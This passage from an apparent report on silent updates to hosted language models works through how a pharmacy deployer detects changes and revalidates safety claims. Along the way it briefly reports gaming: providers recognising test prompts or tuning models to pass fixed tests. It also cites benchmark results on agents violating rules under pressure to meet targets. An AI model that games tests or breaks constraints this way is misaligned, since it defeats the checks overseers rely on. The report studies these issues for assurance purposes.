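| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| B3IT | Temperature near 0 and a visible first token | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Model Equality Testing | Text only | $146 a year, hourly |
| Word counts and similar features | Text only | Thousands of answers per test |
| The pharmacy's urgent tests | Text only | $27 per run |

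The last three still work when a deployer can't set the temperature or see any probabilities. Gao and colleagues ran their test at a temperature of 1, but it only requires that both samples use the same setting. If the provider changes its default, the test will detect a difference, as it should. Most deployers don't need to test hourly. A weekly round of 250 answers would cost less than $10 a year at the same prices. The pharmacy could reasonably run that alongside its urgent tests, if its contract allows such testing.

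Deployers who buy through an intermediary can also compare its replies with the original provider's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this by building a "fingerprint" of a model from a reference endpoint and checking the intermediary's replies against it. The method covers 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families, and can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute model. Such a comparison cannot reveal a change that the original provider has made to both direct access and access through the intermediary.

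All of these tests depend on the provider treating test prompts like any others. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise a fixed set of prompts and answer only those with the original model. Most of the known cases where a model changed but its name did not were mistakes or ordinary updates, so this is a smaller worry for the pharmacy than a fault that affects few requests. The pharmacy's test messages are also harder to recognise because they resemble what patients write, and it can reword some of them each time.

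Cai and colleagues see trusted execution environments as the strongest protection against hidden substitution. These are sealed areas of a processor that can produce a signed record of the code and weights they are running. In a trial with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, the model handled about 3 per cent less text per second inside such an environment than outside it. A deployer could compare the current record with the one from the day of its safety tests, without sending any prompts, but only if the provider installed the hardware and agreed to issue the records.

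## What do providers disclose about changes to their models?

Providers publish a lot about new models and much less about changes to the models they already serve. External tests can show a deployer that a model has changed, but not which component changed. The provider usually knows. If it told the pharmacy that it had retuned a safety classifier on a certain day, the pharmacy could recheck only the claims that depend on that classifier.

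### Scoring the providers

The most detailed comparison is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall introduced in August 2026. It covers nine companies that develop models and offer them through an API, and seven hosts: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

The 29 questions about each developer cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. A yes-or-no question is worth 1 point, and a numerical one, such as the length of a retirement notice, is worth up to 3. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for a company without a comparable chatbot.

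One rater scored all nine developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not rescore the developers. When every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

| Developer | Points | Share of the applicable maximum |
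|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4 per cent. The answers to individual questions are more useful for choosing a provider than these totals, which are a poor guide because a long notice period can earn three times as many points as naming the snapshot that went through the safety evaluation.

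| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Offers the changelog in a form software can read | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
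| Discloses which snapshot runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

By Abraham and Bucknall's figures, most developers do not document changes in the behaviour of particular versions. The number that do is four in their sentence on the subject, but three in the score printed beside it.

The hosts answered four further questions. Six of the seven scored 3 out of 4, and Fireworks AI scored 2. Hosts with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to a deployer. Replicate, Together AI and Groq all scored 3, but Replicate identifies each version by a content hash and Together AI states the numerical precision of each model, while Groq does neither.

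A low score shows that public evidence is missing, not wrongdoing by the company. A provider might carefully retest its model after every change and never publish the results. Access to Meta's API was restricted during parts of the study, so the researchers could not check some of its answers directly. A second rater might have judged borderline cases differently. Many of the documents they cite date from May 2026 or earlier, before the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released this autumn.

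A company can be open about changes and still say little about the model itself. OpenAI has the most points on the scorecard, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives it no points for basic model information such as size and architecture. Google, Mistral and xAI also received none. The pharmacy would gain little from knowing the model's size, but knowing when a filter changed could help it decide when to repeat its urgent tests.

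### Where the chain of custody breaks

A deployer cannot test for everything. The pharmacy can write messages about overdoses, but it probably can't reproduce a provider's tests against skilled attackers, so its safety case might cite the provider's published results instead. For those results to count as evidence about its product, it needs a chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from the published evaluation to the model actually being served. The chain has four links:

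1. The provider names the exact snapshot it evaluated.
2. Customers can still call that snapshot.
3. The provider describes the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.
4. An outsider can verify that the API's replies come from the evaluated system, including its weights, hidden instructions and classifiers.

Abraham and Bucknall checked the first three links in each developer's latest safety document and looked separately for the fourth. They found no complete chain. The ICML 2026 study of 13 providers, which used somewhat different requirements, found none either.

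OpenAI does not state in GPT-5's system card which version of the model produced which score, even though GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. The card is a forty-page report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. It lists scores for several variants under names such as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which refer to product lines that OpenAI could keep updating. API customers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so a pharmacy that had pinned that snapshot could not tell whether the published results described it.

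OpenAI's usage policies also apply to its whole service rather than to particular snapshots, so an outsider can't tell which version of the policies was in force when OpenAI tested the model, or whether that version still applies.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. However, some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it does not describe the model that customers receive. Customers also cannot verify which model answered a request, because the only evidence is the label that Anthropic attaches to the reply.

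The fourth link matters more for published results that the pharmacy can't reproduce than for its own 6,000 tests, which go through the same API as its patients' messages. Even an honest provider can be wrong about what it is serving, as Anthropic was for several weeks in 2025 when some requests went to the wrong servers.

Independent testers could fill some of these gaps, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read to. Cohere, which does well on the scorecard, forbids use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which could cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

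A pharmacy that tests its own assistant is not competing with its provider, so the broader clauses are unlikely to prevent the testing. Cohere's wording is less reassuring, and a deployer would be safer with written permission. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, but one of their suggested conditions is non-commercial intent, which a pharmacy chain might not meet.

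### What the changelogs contain

Changelogs record launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), one of the fuller examples, consists mostly of new models, new features, prices and account controls. Many entries help programmers keep their software running. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, for example, it listed which settings in code written for Haiku 4.5 would now cause errors. The pharmacy could use such a list to prevent crashes, but would still have to find out whether the new model recognises an overdose.

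A few entries concern models that customers were already using. According to one from 3 November, text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries Anthropic's watermark. Requests to Sonnet 4.6 that change the sampling settings may produce text without the watermark, which suggests that the watermark works through the sampling code. Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights and configuration fixed does not cover that code, so Anthropic could add the watermark without changing any model's name.

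The entry gives the date and the models but no test results. A watermark that only affects choices between almost equally likely words shouldn't change the pharmacy's code word, since no other word should be nearly as likely in its place. Anthropic doesn't state this in the entry, so the pharmacy would have to run its urgent tests to be sure. The entry would still give a likely explanation to a deployer whose monitor raised an alarm in early November, since Gao and colleagues' test can detect watermarks.

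On 7 October Anthropic announced a change to the web-fetching tool in its hosted service for agents. To make it harder for attackers to extract data, the tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message. Addresses in the deployer's standing instructions do not count. If the pharmacy had built its assistant on this service and listed the addresses of its leaflets in those instructions, the assistant could no longer have opened them. It might then have answered from memory, which would threaten Claim B (accurate routine answers). Anthropic clearly described the error and a workaround, but announced the restriction as already in force.

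Some notices come later still. On 20 October Anthropic told customers of the same service that their agents now followed two company-wide settings for web search, one in effect since 6 October and the other since 14 October. A deployer that used the changelog to work out which version it had tested would have attributed results from the new system to the old one.

Information about safety classifiers can also appear in entries about other subjects. The refusal category "frontier_llm" appears in the log only in a billing entry, where Anthropic explains that it will charge for refusals in this category and two others because it measures few false positives in them. Anthropic gives no figure, though a deployer would want to know how few there are and on what kind of message.

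Providers publish before-and-after safety results when they launch a new model. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) compares each recent Claude model with its predecessor. One test uses requests that could reinforce disordered eating, such as asking for a dangerously low calorie target. Through the API, Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies 95.64 per cent of the time, against 96.89 per cent for Opus 5. The share of replies that were not harmless therefore rose by about two-fifths, from 3.11 to 4.36 per cent. A pharmacy that uses Claude to answer questions about slimming medicines would want to look into that increase before it switched.

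The Future Society, a think tank, covered more developers in its study of 143 changelogs. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* sorts the updates into eight types and compares each type with the sources of systemic risk in EU rules. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that can spread through the many products and services that depend on a model.

The study's figure of 61.1 per cent is therefore the share of updates that might raise the risk, given the kind of change involved. It does not mean that anyone tested those updates and found them more dangerous. Neither that figure nor the 4.8 per cent for updates focused on safety and security corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the percentages may be based on a different total, perhaps because some entries contained several updates. The low share of safety updates could mean that developers rarely work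 on safety between releases, or that they often retune their classifiers without recording it in the changelog.

The study shows that updates can change a model substantially without a major launch. Updated models were on average 10.2 per cent more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3 per cent more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their initial releases.

### Published system prompts

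Some providers publish their chatbots' system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers the Claude website and apps and has several dated entries for some models. A researcher who notices that the chatbot has become more cautious can check whether a new instruction appeared around that time.

The record is incomplete even for the chatbot. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on and in some other chats.

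These pages are of little use to API customers, because updates to the chatbot's prompt do not apply to the API. A new prompt in the app therefore gives the pharmacy no reason to retest its assistant. But the pharmacy cannot learn from the pages whether the API adds hidden instructions that might conflict with the pharmacy's.

The prompt can change which of two models scores higher on a test. Anthropic compared how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 acknowledged other points of view on political questions. With no added instructions, the newer model did so 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45.7 per cent for the older one. With the Claude website's prompt, which calls for even-handedness, the newer model scored higher, at 60.2 per cent against 52.9. The pharmacy could not tell from either result how the models would compare under its own instructions.

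xAI promised in May 2025 to publish the instructions for Grok's bot on X, which API customers do not receive. Publication would have been of limited help even on X that July, when a code change brought back old instructions. To catch such a fault, readers would need to see what the running system sends to the model, which may differ from the text the company believes it is using.

### A notice the pharmacy could use

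A usable notice would list the component that is changing, the date of the change, the affected model names and the results of the same safety tests before and after. It would also let customers return to the previous version, at least for a while. If the pharmacy's provider planned to tighten its self-harm filter, the invented notice below would give the pharmacy what it needs.

| Item | Notice |
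|---|---|
| Component | The classifier that screens messages about self-harm. Weights, hidden instructions, routing and sampling code stay the same. |
| Dates | Customers can test the new classifier from 1 February 2027. It takes effect on 1 March at 09:00 UTC. |
| Affected names | The snapshot model-a-2026-10 and the alias model-a, on our own API. Cloud hosts follow on 15 March. |
| Harmful requests blocked | 4,550 of 5,000 before; 4,850 of 5,000 after |
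| Requests for urgent medical help wrongly blocked | 2 of 10,000 before; 20 of 10,000 after |
| What customers will see | The API marks each blocked message as a refusal. |
| Way back | Customers can ask to keep the old classifier until 30 April. |

Most customers would see this as a clear improvement, since the filter stops 300 more harmful requests out of 5,000. The fifth row is alarming for the pharmacy, though, because the new classifier wrongly blocks 1 urgent message in 500, twice the limit in Claim A (fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 missed). Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 1 in 820 and 1 in 320, so even the low end of that range is over the limit. If the notice had described only the extra protection against self-harm, the pharmacy might have thought the update was an improvement.

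The pharmacy can also use the notice to work out a fix. It can change its software to send any reply marked as a refusal to a pharmacist, so that blocked messages are not missed, and then run its 3,000 urgent messages through the new classifier during February. Since the weights stay the same, pharmacists would not have to reread every routine answer, though they should check a sample for wrongly blocked questions.

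Since Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's API has returned a "refusal" marker when a classifier blocks a request to the model. Anthropic also lets customers stay on older data formats for a time. When its file service left testing in August, software that sent the old header still received the old format.

Anthropic went further in September, when it introduced a check that rejects requests if the customer has edited earlier parts of a conversation. Some customers can see which of their requests would fail the check before they decide to enforce it. A provider could introduce a classifier the same way, by marking the messages the classifier would have blocked but still answering them. The pharmacy would then learn about the problem from its real traffic, without any patient receiving a refusal.

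A permanent option to return to the old classifier would be harder to justify. If that classifier let through requests for dangerous information, the provider would have good reason to withdraw it from everyone. Two months of access would still give the pharmacy enough time to change its software.

### When would the provider have to send it?

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

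- A **capability trigger** applies when a model's scores on a set of benchmarks shift by more than a fixed amount, when its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or when it gains a dangerous capability it did not have before. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full.
- A **drift trigger** applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold. One example is a change in how reliably it follows a required format. The provider must then update its documentation.
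- A **component trigger** applies when the provider changes a part of the system around the weights, such as a hidden instruction, classifier, router or tool. The provider must then log the change publicly within a fixed period.

The first two triggers could easily miss the pharmacy's problem. Eighteen extra refusals in 10,000 messages would hardly register on a general safety test, and a test set without overdose messages would not show them at all. The component trigger would apply however small the effect, so it is the most useful of the three for a deployer with a strict claim, although no trigger can make a provider report a fault it has not noticed. Its list of components should also include sampling code, where one of Anthropic's faults in 2025 occurred.

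A duty to log every component change could also produce more notices than anyone would read. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that disclosing every change would overload users, while disclosing nothing would leave them relying on habits formed with an earlier version. During emergency care, for example, a doctor may have access to an update's documentation but no time to read it. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore want thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose, when and to whom.

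By their own account, a change's importance depends on who is using the system and for what. The provider doesn't know that the pharmacy relies on an exact code word, so it can't set a threshold that protects it. A complete, machine-readable log would work better, with alerts that each deployer sets for itself. The pharmacy could choose to receive alerts about every change to classifiers and sampling code but none about image handling. According to the scorecard, only two of the nine developers publish a machine-readable changelog.

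*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes a proposal by The Future Society to sort updates into tiers by type. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would require a simplified assessment or none. The proposal would encourage safety improvements.

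This takes less work than assessing every change, and it lets providers release a fix that plainly reduces risk without delay. But the tiers work poorly for the pharmacy. Launching an app on a new kind of phone would fall in the top tier, while the tighter self-harm filter, which invalidates Claim A, would count as a safety improvement. Whether a change is an improvement depends partly on the product, so the safety tier should encourage quick release but still require providers to tell their customers.

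Proposals that rely on fixed tests are also open to gaming. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might tune a model to stay within the thresholds on the chosen tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Even a team acting in good faith will work hardest on a set of 5,000 known messages if it has to explain every failure on them, and the before-and-after results in its notices will gradually become less informative.

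Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders run secret ones, and expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. If the tests rotate, deployers cannot tell from the results whether the model has changed, unless the provider runs both the old and the new version on each fresh set. The component trigger is harder to game in this way because it depends on what the provider changed, not on how the model scored. But it works only if the provider keeps an honest and complete log, which the pharmacy can partly check against the dates of its own alarms.

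## How much of the old evidence survives an update?

Once a deployer knows that its model has changed, or soon will, it has to decide how much testing to repeat. A new model can be worse at the particular kinds of case a safety claim covers, even though providers usually present it as better than the last and it often is on average.

### A better average with a failed claim

Suppose the pharmacy's provider releases a new model, and the pharmacy runs all 6,000 of its test messages through it before switching.

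| | Old model | Fixed | Newly wrong | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 3,000 routine messages | 120 | 75 | 45 | 90 |
| Misses in 3,000 urgent messages | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 120 | 75 | 51 | 96 |

The new model misses 0.2 per cent of urgent messages, twice the limit in Claim A (fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 missed). Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would still approve the switch, because overall accuracy rises from 98 to 98.4 per cent, which means a fifth fewer errors.

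The pharmacy has to show that the true rate is below the limit, and six misses don't show that, because they are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 250. They don't prove that the rate is above the limit either. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a test of this size would produce six or more misses about 8 per cent of the time.

Claim B (accurate routine answers) needs work too, even though the error rate has fallen from 4 to 3 per cent. The pharmacists accepted the old errors only after reading them, and they haven't read the 45 new ones. Both models were wrong on the other 45 questions, but perhaps in different ways, and an answer that used to omit a side effect might now give the wrong dose. The pharmacists should therefore read all 90 of the new model's wrong answers.

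### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The pharmacy has 51 of them. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of flips by all test cases, which gives the pharmacy a rate of 0.85 per cent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 0.87 per cent. The two rates are close here but would differ much more if the old model had often been wrong.

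Echterhoff and colleagues replaced one base model with its successor, such as Llama 1 with Llama 2, and retrained the same task-specific add-on for each. They found negative flips across a range of tasks, though the models they studied are now several generations old. They also proposed counting cases where both models are wrong but give different answers, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. They cut negative flips by up to 40 per cent by training the new add-on to imitate the old model where the new one would otherwise go wrong. A customer of a hosted model usually can't do this, because it requires access to the weights.

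The best recent figures come from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They used the same prompt to ask successive models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

| Update | Negative flips, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% |
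| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |

These figures must be shares of all cases, although Yu and colleagues describe them as shares of the grades the old model got right. GPT-4o mini matched the human grade in about 58 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 mini's score was over 20 points lower. Losing 28 per cent of the correct grades would have lowered the score by only 16 points. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

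The Flash Lite update produced flips even though it raised accuracy on both test sets. The smallest flip rate was for the switch Google made automatically in October 2026. A rate of 2.3 per cent would be 23 times the limit in Claim A, although an overdose is usually easier to recognise than relevance, which is a matter of degree. The flip rate also depended on the prompt: for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, it rose from 4.8 to 11.5 per cent when the researchers used a more elaborate prompt with a scoring rubric.

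Safety behaviour can also get worse between versions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules when under pressure to meet a target. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the rate of serious violations fell in five and rose in four. Two of the rises were too large to attribute to chance. The rate rose from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40 to 62.8 per cent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. The scenarios are deliberately hard, so these rates don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

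*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to the same 12 clinical scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes moved the answer closer to clinical guidelines and others moved it further away.

### Which flips are real, and can anyone predict them?

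Some apparent flips are only chance variation in a model's answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small open models each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but results on about a fifth of the questions changed by more than the estimated noise, almost as many for the worse as for the better. Comparing a single run of each model missed 42 per cent of those changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were within the noise.

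The pharmacy can still estimate its overall miss rate by running each message once. It should run the doubtful messages several times to find out which wordings the new model fails on.

The pharmacy could save work by testing only the messages most likely to flip, if it could identify them. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates of open models, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift in the probabilities behind it. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates, and most require access to the model's internals. They also tried sending risky cases back to the old model, which is possible only while somebody still serves it.

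Even if the old model answered a case consistently, an update can make the answer wrong. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied how updates within OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family affected the detection of toxic comments. Of the answers that flipped from right to wrong, 64 per cent were on comments that a model had answered the same way in all 20 repeated runs. The pharmacy therefore has little choice but to rerun the whole urgent set.

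### How many fresh tests a claim needs

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p) to the power of n. The highest miss rate that a clean run leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact number of tests is 2,995, so the pharmacists wrote 3,000 messages.

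| Clean tests | Highest miss rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | about 7.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, broke no rules in the 40 scenarios of *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, but the paper still gives an upper bound of 8.81 per cent on its violation rate. This is a little above 7.5 per cent because the calculation uses a stricter kind of interval. The model completed 80 runs, two for each scenario, but the bound is based on 40 because two versions of one scenario are not independent tests.

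Likewise, if the pharmacists had written 300 messages and reworded each one ten ways, they would have 3,000 messages but much less than 3,000 tests' worth of evidence. An assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can build that doubt into the calculation using the method in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

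After an update, the pharmacy needs replies from the new version, but it can reuse the messages if it has not adjusted the product to fit them. Suppose it sees the six misses, rewrites its instructions until the new model catches all six, and then reruns the test with no misses. That result is weak evidence about other patients' messages, because the pharmacy chose instructions that made those in the test pass. It would need a new set of messages to support Claim A.

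### Borrowing evidence from the old version

One major safety standard, IEC 61508, requires something close to throwing away 3,000 clean results because the model has changed. It accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They consider it reasonable to object that the rule is too strict, since small changes to a system rarely ruin its reliability and the old record is still relevant.

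Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate what the old record is worth. Their example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which the operator replaces with a version it believes to be better. They assume that:

- both versions do the same job in the same environment;
- each version has a fixed probability of failing when called on, and the tests are independent and typical of real use;
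- the assessor has a stated confidence, 1 − α, that the old version's failure rate is no higher than some figure r;
- the assessor has a stated confidence, c, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

They then assume the worst about everything else. Before anyone tests the new version, its expected failure rate could be as high as:

1 − (c − α)(1 − r)

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old version fails no more than 1 time in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The formula then gives a failure probability of 0.111, or about 1 in 9. The figure is so high because it reflects the worst case, in which the new version fails every time if either belief is wrong.

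New tests soon rule out anything that bad. Ten clean tests bring the expected rate down to 0.005, and 1,000 bring it to 0.00104. But no number of clean tests can bring it below 0.001, because the assumptions don't imply that either version is better than that. The pharmacy's old results support a rate of 1 in 1,000 and no lower, so on these assumptions it could never use them to get an expected rate below the limit in Claim A.

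An assessor who knows more about the old version can do better, but often not by much. In one comparison, an assessor had a full statistical description of the old version's reliability and 90 per cent confidence that the new version was no worse, but still needed 100,000 clean tests where the ordinary formula required about 40,000. With complete confidence, 100,000 tests provided as much assurance as 175,000 under the ordinary formula. The comparison is rough because the two methods measure slightly different things. Old evidence therefore saves testing only when the assessor has very good reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

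Littlewood et al. and Salako et al. discuss what those grounds might be. An engineer may have fixed a known fault and changed nothing else, or added an independent safety check to an otherwise unchanged system. A better development process provides weaker support, because a good process occasionally produces a poor system.

These grounds are mostly missing for a language model. Retraining changes the weights behind every answer, unlike a fix for a single fault. Past updates also have a poor record, since the violation rate fell in only five of nine successors in the tests of rule-breaking agents. If the pharmacy based c on that record, c would be only slightly above one half, and the worst-case failure rate before testing would be about 1 in 2. The second assumption is also doubtful, because a provider can change the failure rate by changing the serving stack.

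Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a more reliable component can make the whole system less reliable if the component's specification omits something the system needs. An update might make a provider's model better at giving clear, sympathetic safety advice, but the pharmacy also needs a code word, which no provider's specification mentions.

A mathematical proof would be much stronger support. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around a model's current weights where every version meets a stated requirement, then keep the update inside it. They tested the method on tasks such as recognising images and classifying hate speech. Only whoever trains the model can use this method, and the provider would need the pharmacy's requirement and some of the pharmacy's data before starting.

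### Tracing a change to the claims it affects

A deployer can reduce the work through change impact analysis, which means finding out what the change could have affected. The deployer identifies the component that changed, finds every assumption about it in the safety case, and follows those assumptions up to the claims that depend on them. It then keeps the evidence that the change cannot have affected.

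| Change | What the pharmacy can keep | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy adds a leaflet for one new medicine | Most results for other medicines | Questions about that medicine, and a sample of the rest |
| The provider retunes a safety classifier | Pharmacists' review of routine answers | All urgent tests, and a sample of routine ones to look for refusals |
| The provider releases a new model | Test messages, scoring rules, and tests of the pharmacy's own software and staffing | All 6,000 tests, and the review of every error |

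Even in the last row, much of the file survives. The pharmacists do not have to work out again what urgent messages look like or what counts as an error, or recheck whether the software passes a conversation on when it finds the code word. They can also reuse the test messages, which were probably more work to write than to run.

The analysis preserves less of the old evidence when the change is inside the model. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, which proposes a way to validate dietary advice from AI, allows partial revalidation only for an isolated change that cannot alter clinical decisions. A change to the model, the prompt policy, the safety rules or the sources the model consults requires repeating every validation stage it affects, possibly all of them. Nobody can identify the weights that recognise an overdose and show that an update did not change them, so new weights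 affect every claim about the model's answers.

Impact analysis is easier if the deployer has divided its safety case into modules. Each module states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The pharmacy might use three:

- **Model:** the assistant gives the code word for all but 1 in 1,000 urgent messages.
- **Software:** if a reply contains the code word, the conversation reaches the pharmacist's queue within five seconds.
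- **Staffing:** a pharmacist answers within three minutes, assuming that no more than 20 conversations an hour arrive.

When the model changes, the pharmacy reopens the first module and checks whether the other two can still rely on it. Suppose the new model catches every urgent message but also flags many routine ones, so that 60 conversations an hour reach the queue. The model module passes, but the staffing module fails because its assumption no longer holds. Without modules, the pharmacy might have recorded the new model as a plain improvement in its safety case. The method catches this problem only if someone wrote the assumption down.

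### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

No model update can change the pharmacy's plain word search, which sends messages containing terms such as "overdose" straight to a pharmacist.

Suppose the search catches 2,400 of the 3,000 urgent test messages. That result stays valid under any model, as long as patients' wording doesn't change. The model matters only for the remaining fifth of messages. To keep the overall miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the model has to miss fewer than 1 in 200 of those. By the 3/n rule, the pharmacy can show this by testing the model on the 600 messages the search didn't catch, provided the model misses none. The pharmacy should allow a small margin, because the share that the search catches is itself an estimate.

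The pharmacy has to run the new model and the search over the same messages and count the urgent ones that both miss. The two may fail on the same messages, so multiplying their separate miss rates (0.2 per cent for the model and 20 per cent for the search) could give too low a figure. The product is 0.04 per cent, well within the limit. But a patient who writes "took the whole strip, feel a bit odd" uses none of the listed words and may not sound alarmed enough for the model to flag the message either. If the search caught four of the new model's six misses, two misses in 3,000 would remain. The true rate could then still be about 0.2 per cent, so Claim A would still lack support.

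Adding such a check to an existing system is one of the strongest reasons to claim that the system is no worse than before. Salako and colleagues explain that the combined system can miss only cases that the original would also have missed. They allow for rare exceptions, and the pharmacy's queue could be one. If the word search sends every question about avoiding an overdose to a pharmacist, patients in real danger may wait longer.

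The word search is also useful for monitoring. Whenever it catches an urgent message that the model answered as routine, the pharmacy learns of a miss without a patient being harmed. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking live measurements like this to the claims they affect, so that a reading outside its agreed range triggers a review of the claim. The pharmacy could track disagreements between the search and the model, refusals, and the number of conversations in the queue.

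Such indicators reveal large failures much sooner than small ones. If the search catches 16 of the pharmacy's 20 urgent messages a week, the pharmacy would notice within a day or so if a classifier blocked every message about an overdose. But if the model's miss rate rose to 1 in 100, the pharmacy would see about one disagreement every six weeks. A month without disagreements is therefore very weak evidence for Claim A, and monitoring cannot replace the tests.

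### Release gates

Before testing a new model, a deployer should decide which results would be good enough. Chishti and colleagues propose writing these requirements as "production contracts", measurable rules for how the model must behave. In their example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, structured output must always follow the required format, and there must be no security violations. The deployer groups its tests by type of risk and scores each group separately. A release gate then blocks the update if any group falls short, even if the overall average is high.

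They tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and authentication was stable across the models, but structured output varied. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Grouping the tests showed that the problem was in structured output, which a single pass rate would have hidden.

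The trial is too small to show that a gate can protect a strict claim. Even if a model passed all 25 prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 11 per cent, and repeating the same prompts adds little evidence. A rule of zero security violations is easy to satisfy when there are few security tests. Chishti and colleagues used the chatbot website, where they could not fix the exact model version. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and had no systematic way to choose prompts.

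The pharmacy can use the statistics above to set its threshold for Claim A, but requiring no misses in 3,000 tests would often reject good models. A model that misses only 1 urgent message in 10,000 would fail 26 per cent of the time. If the pharmacists wrote 1,750 more test messages and allowed at most one miss in all 4,750, that model would fail only 8 per cent of the time. A model exactly at the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 would still have only a 5 per cent chance of passing.

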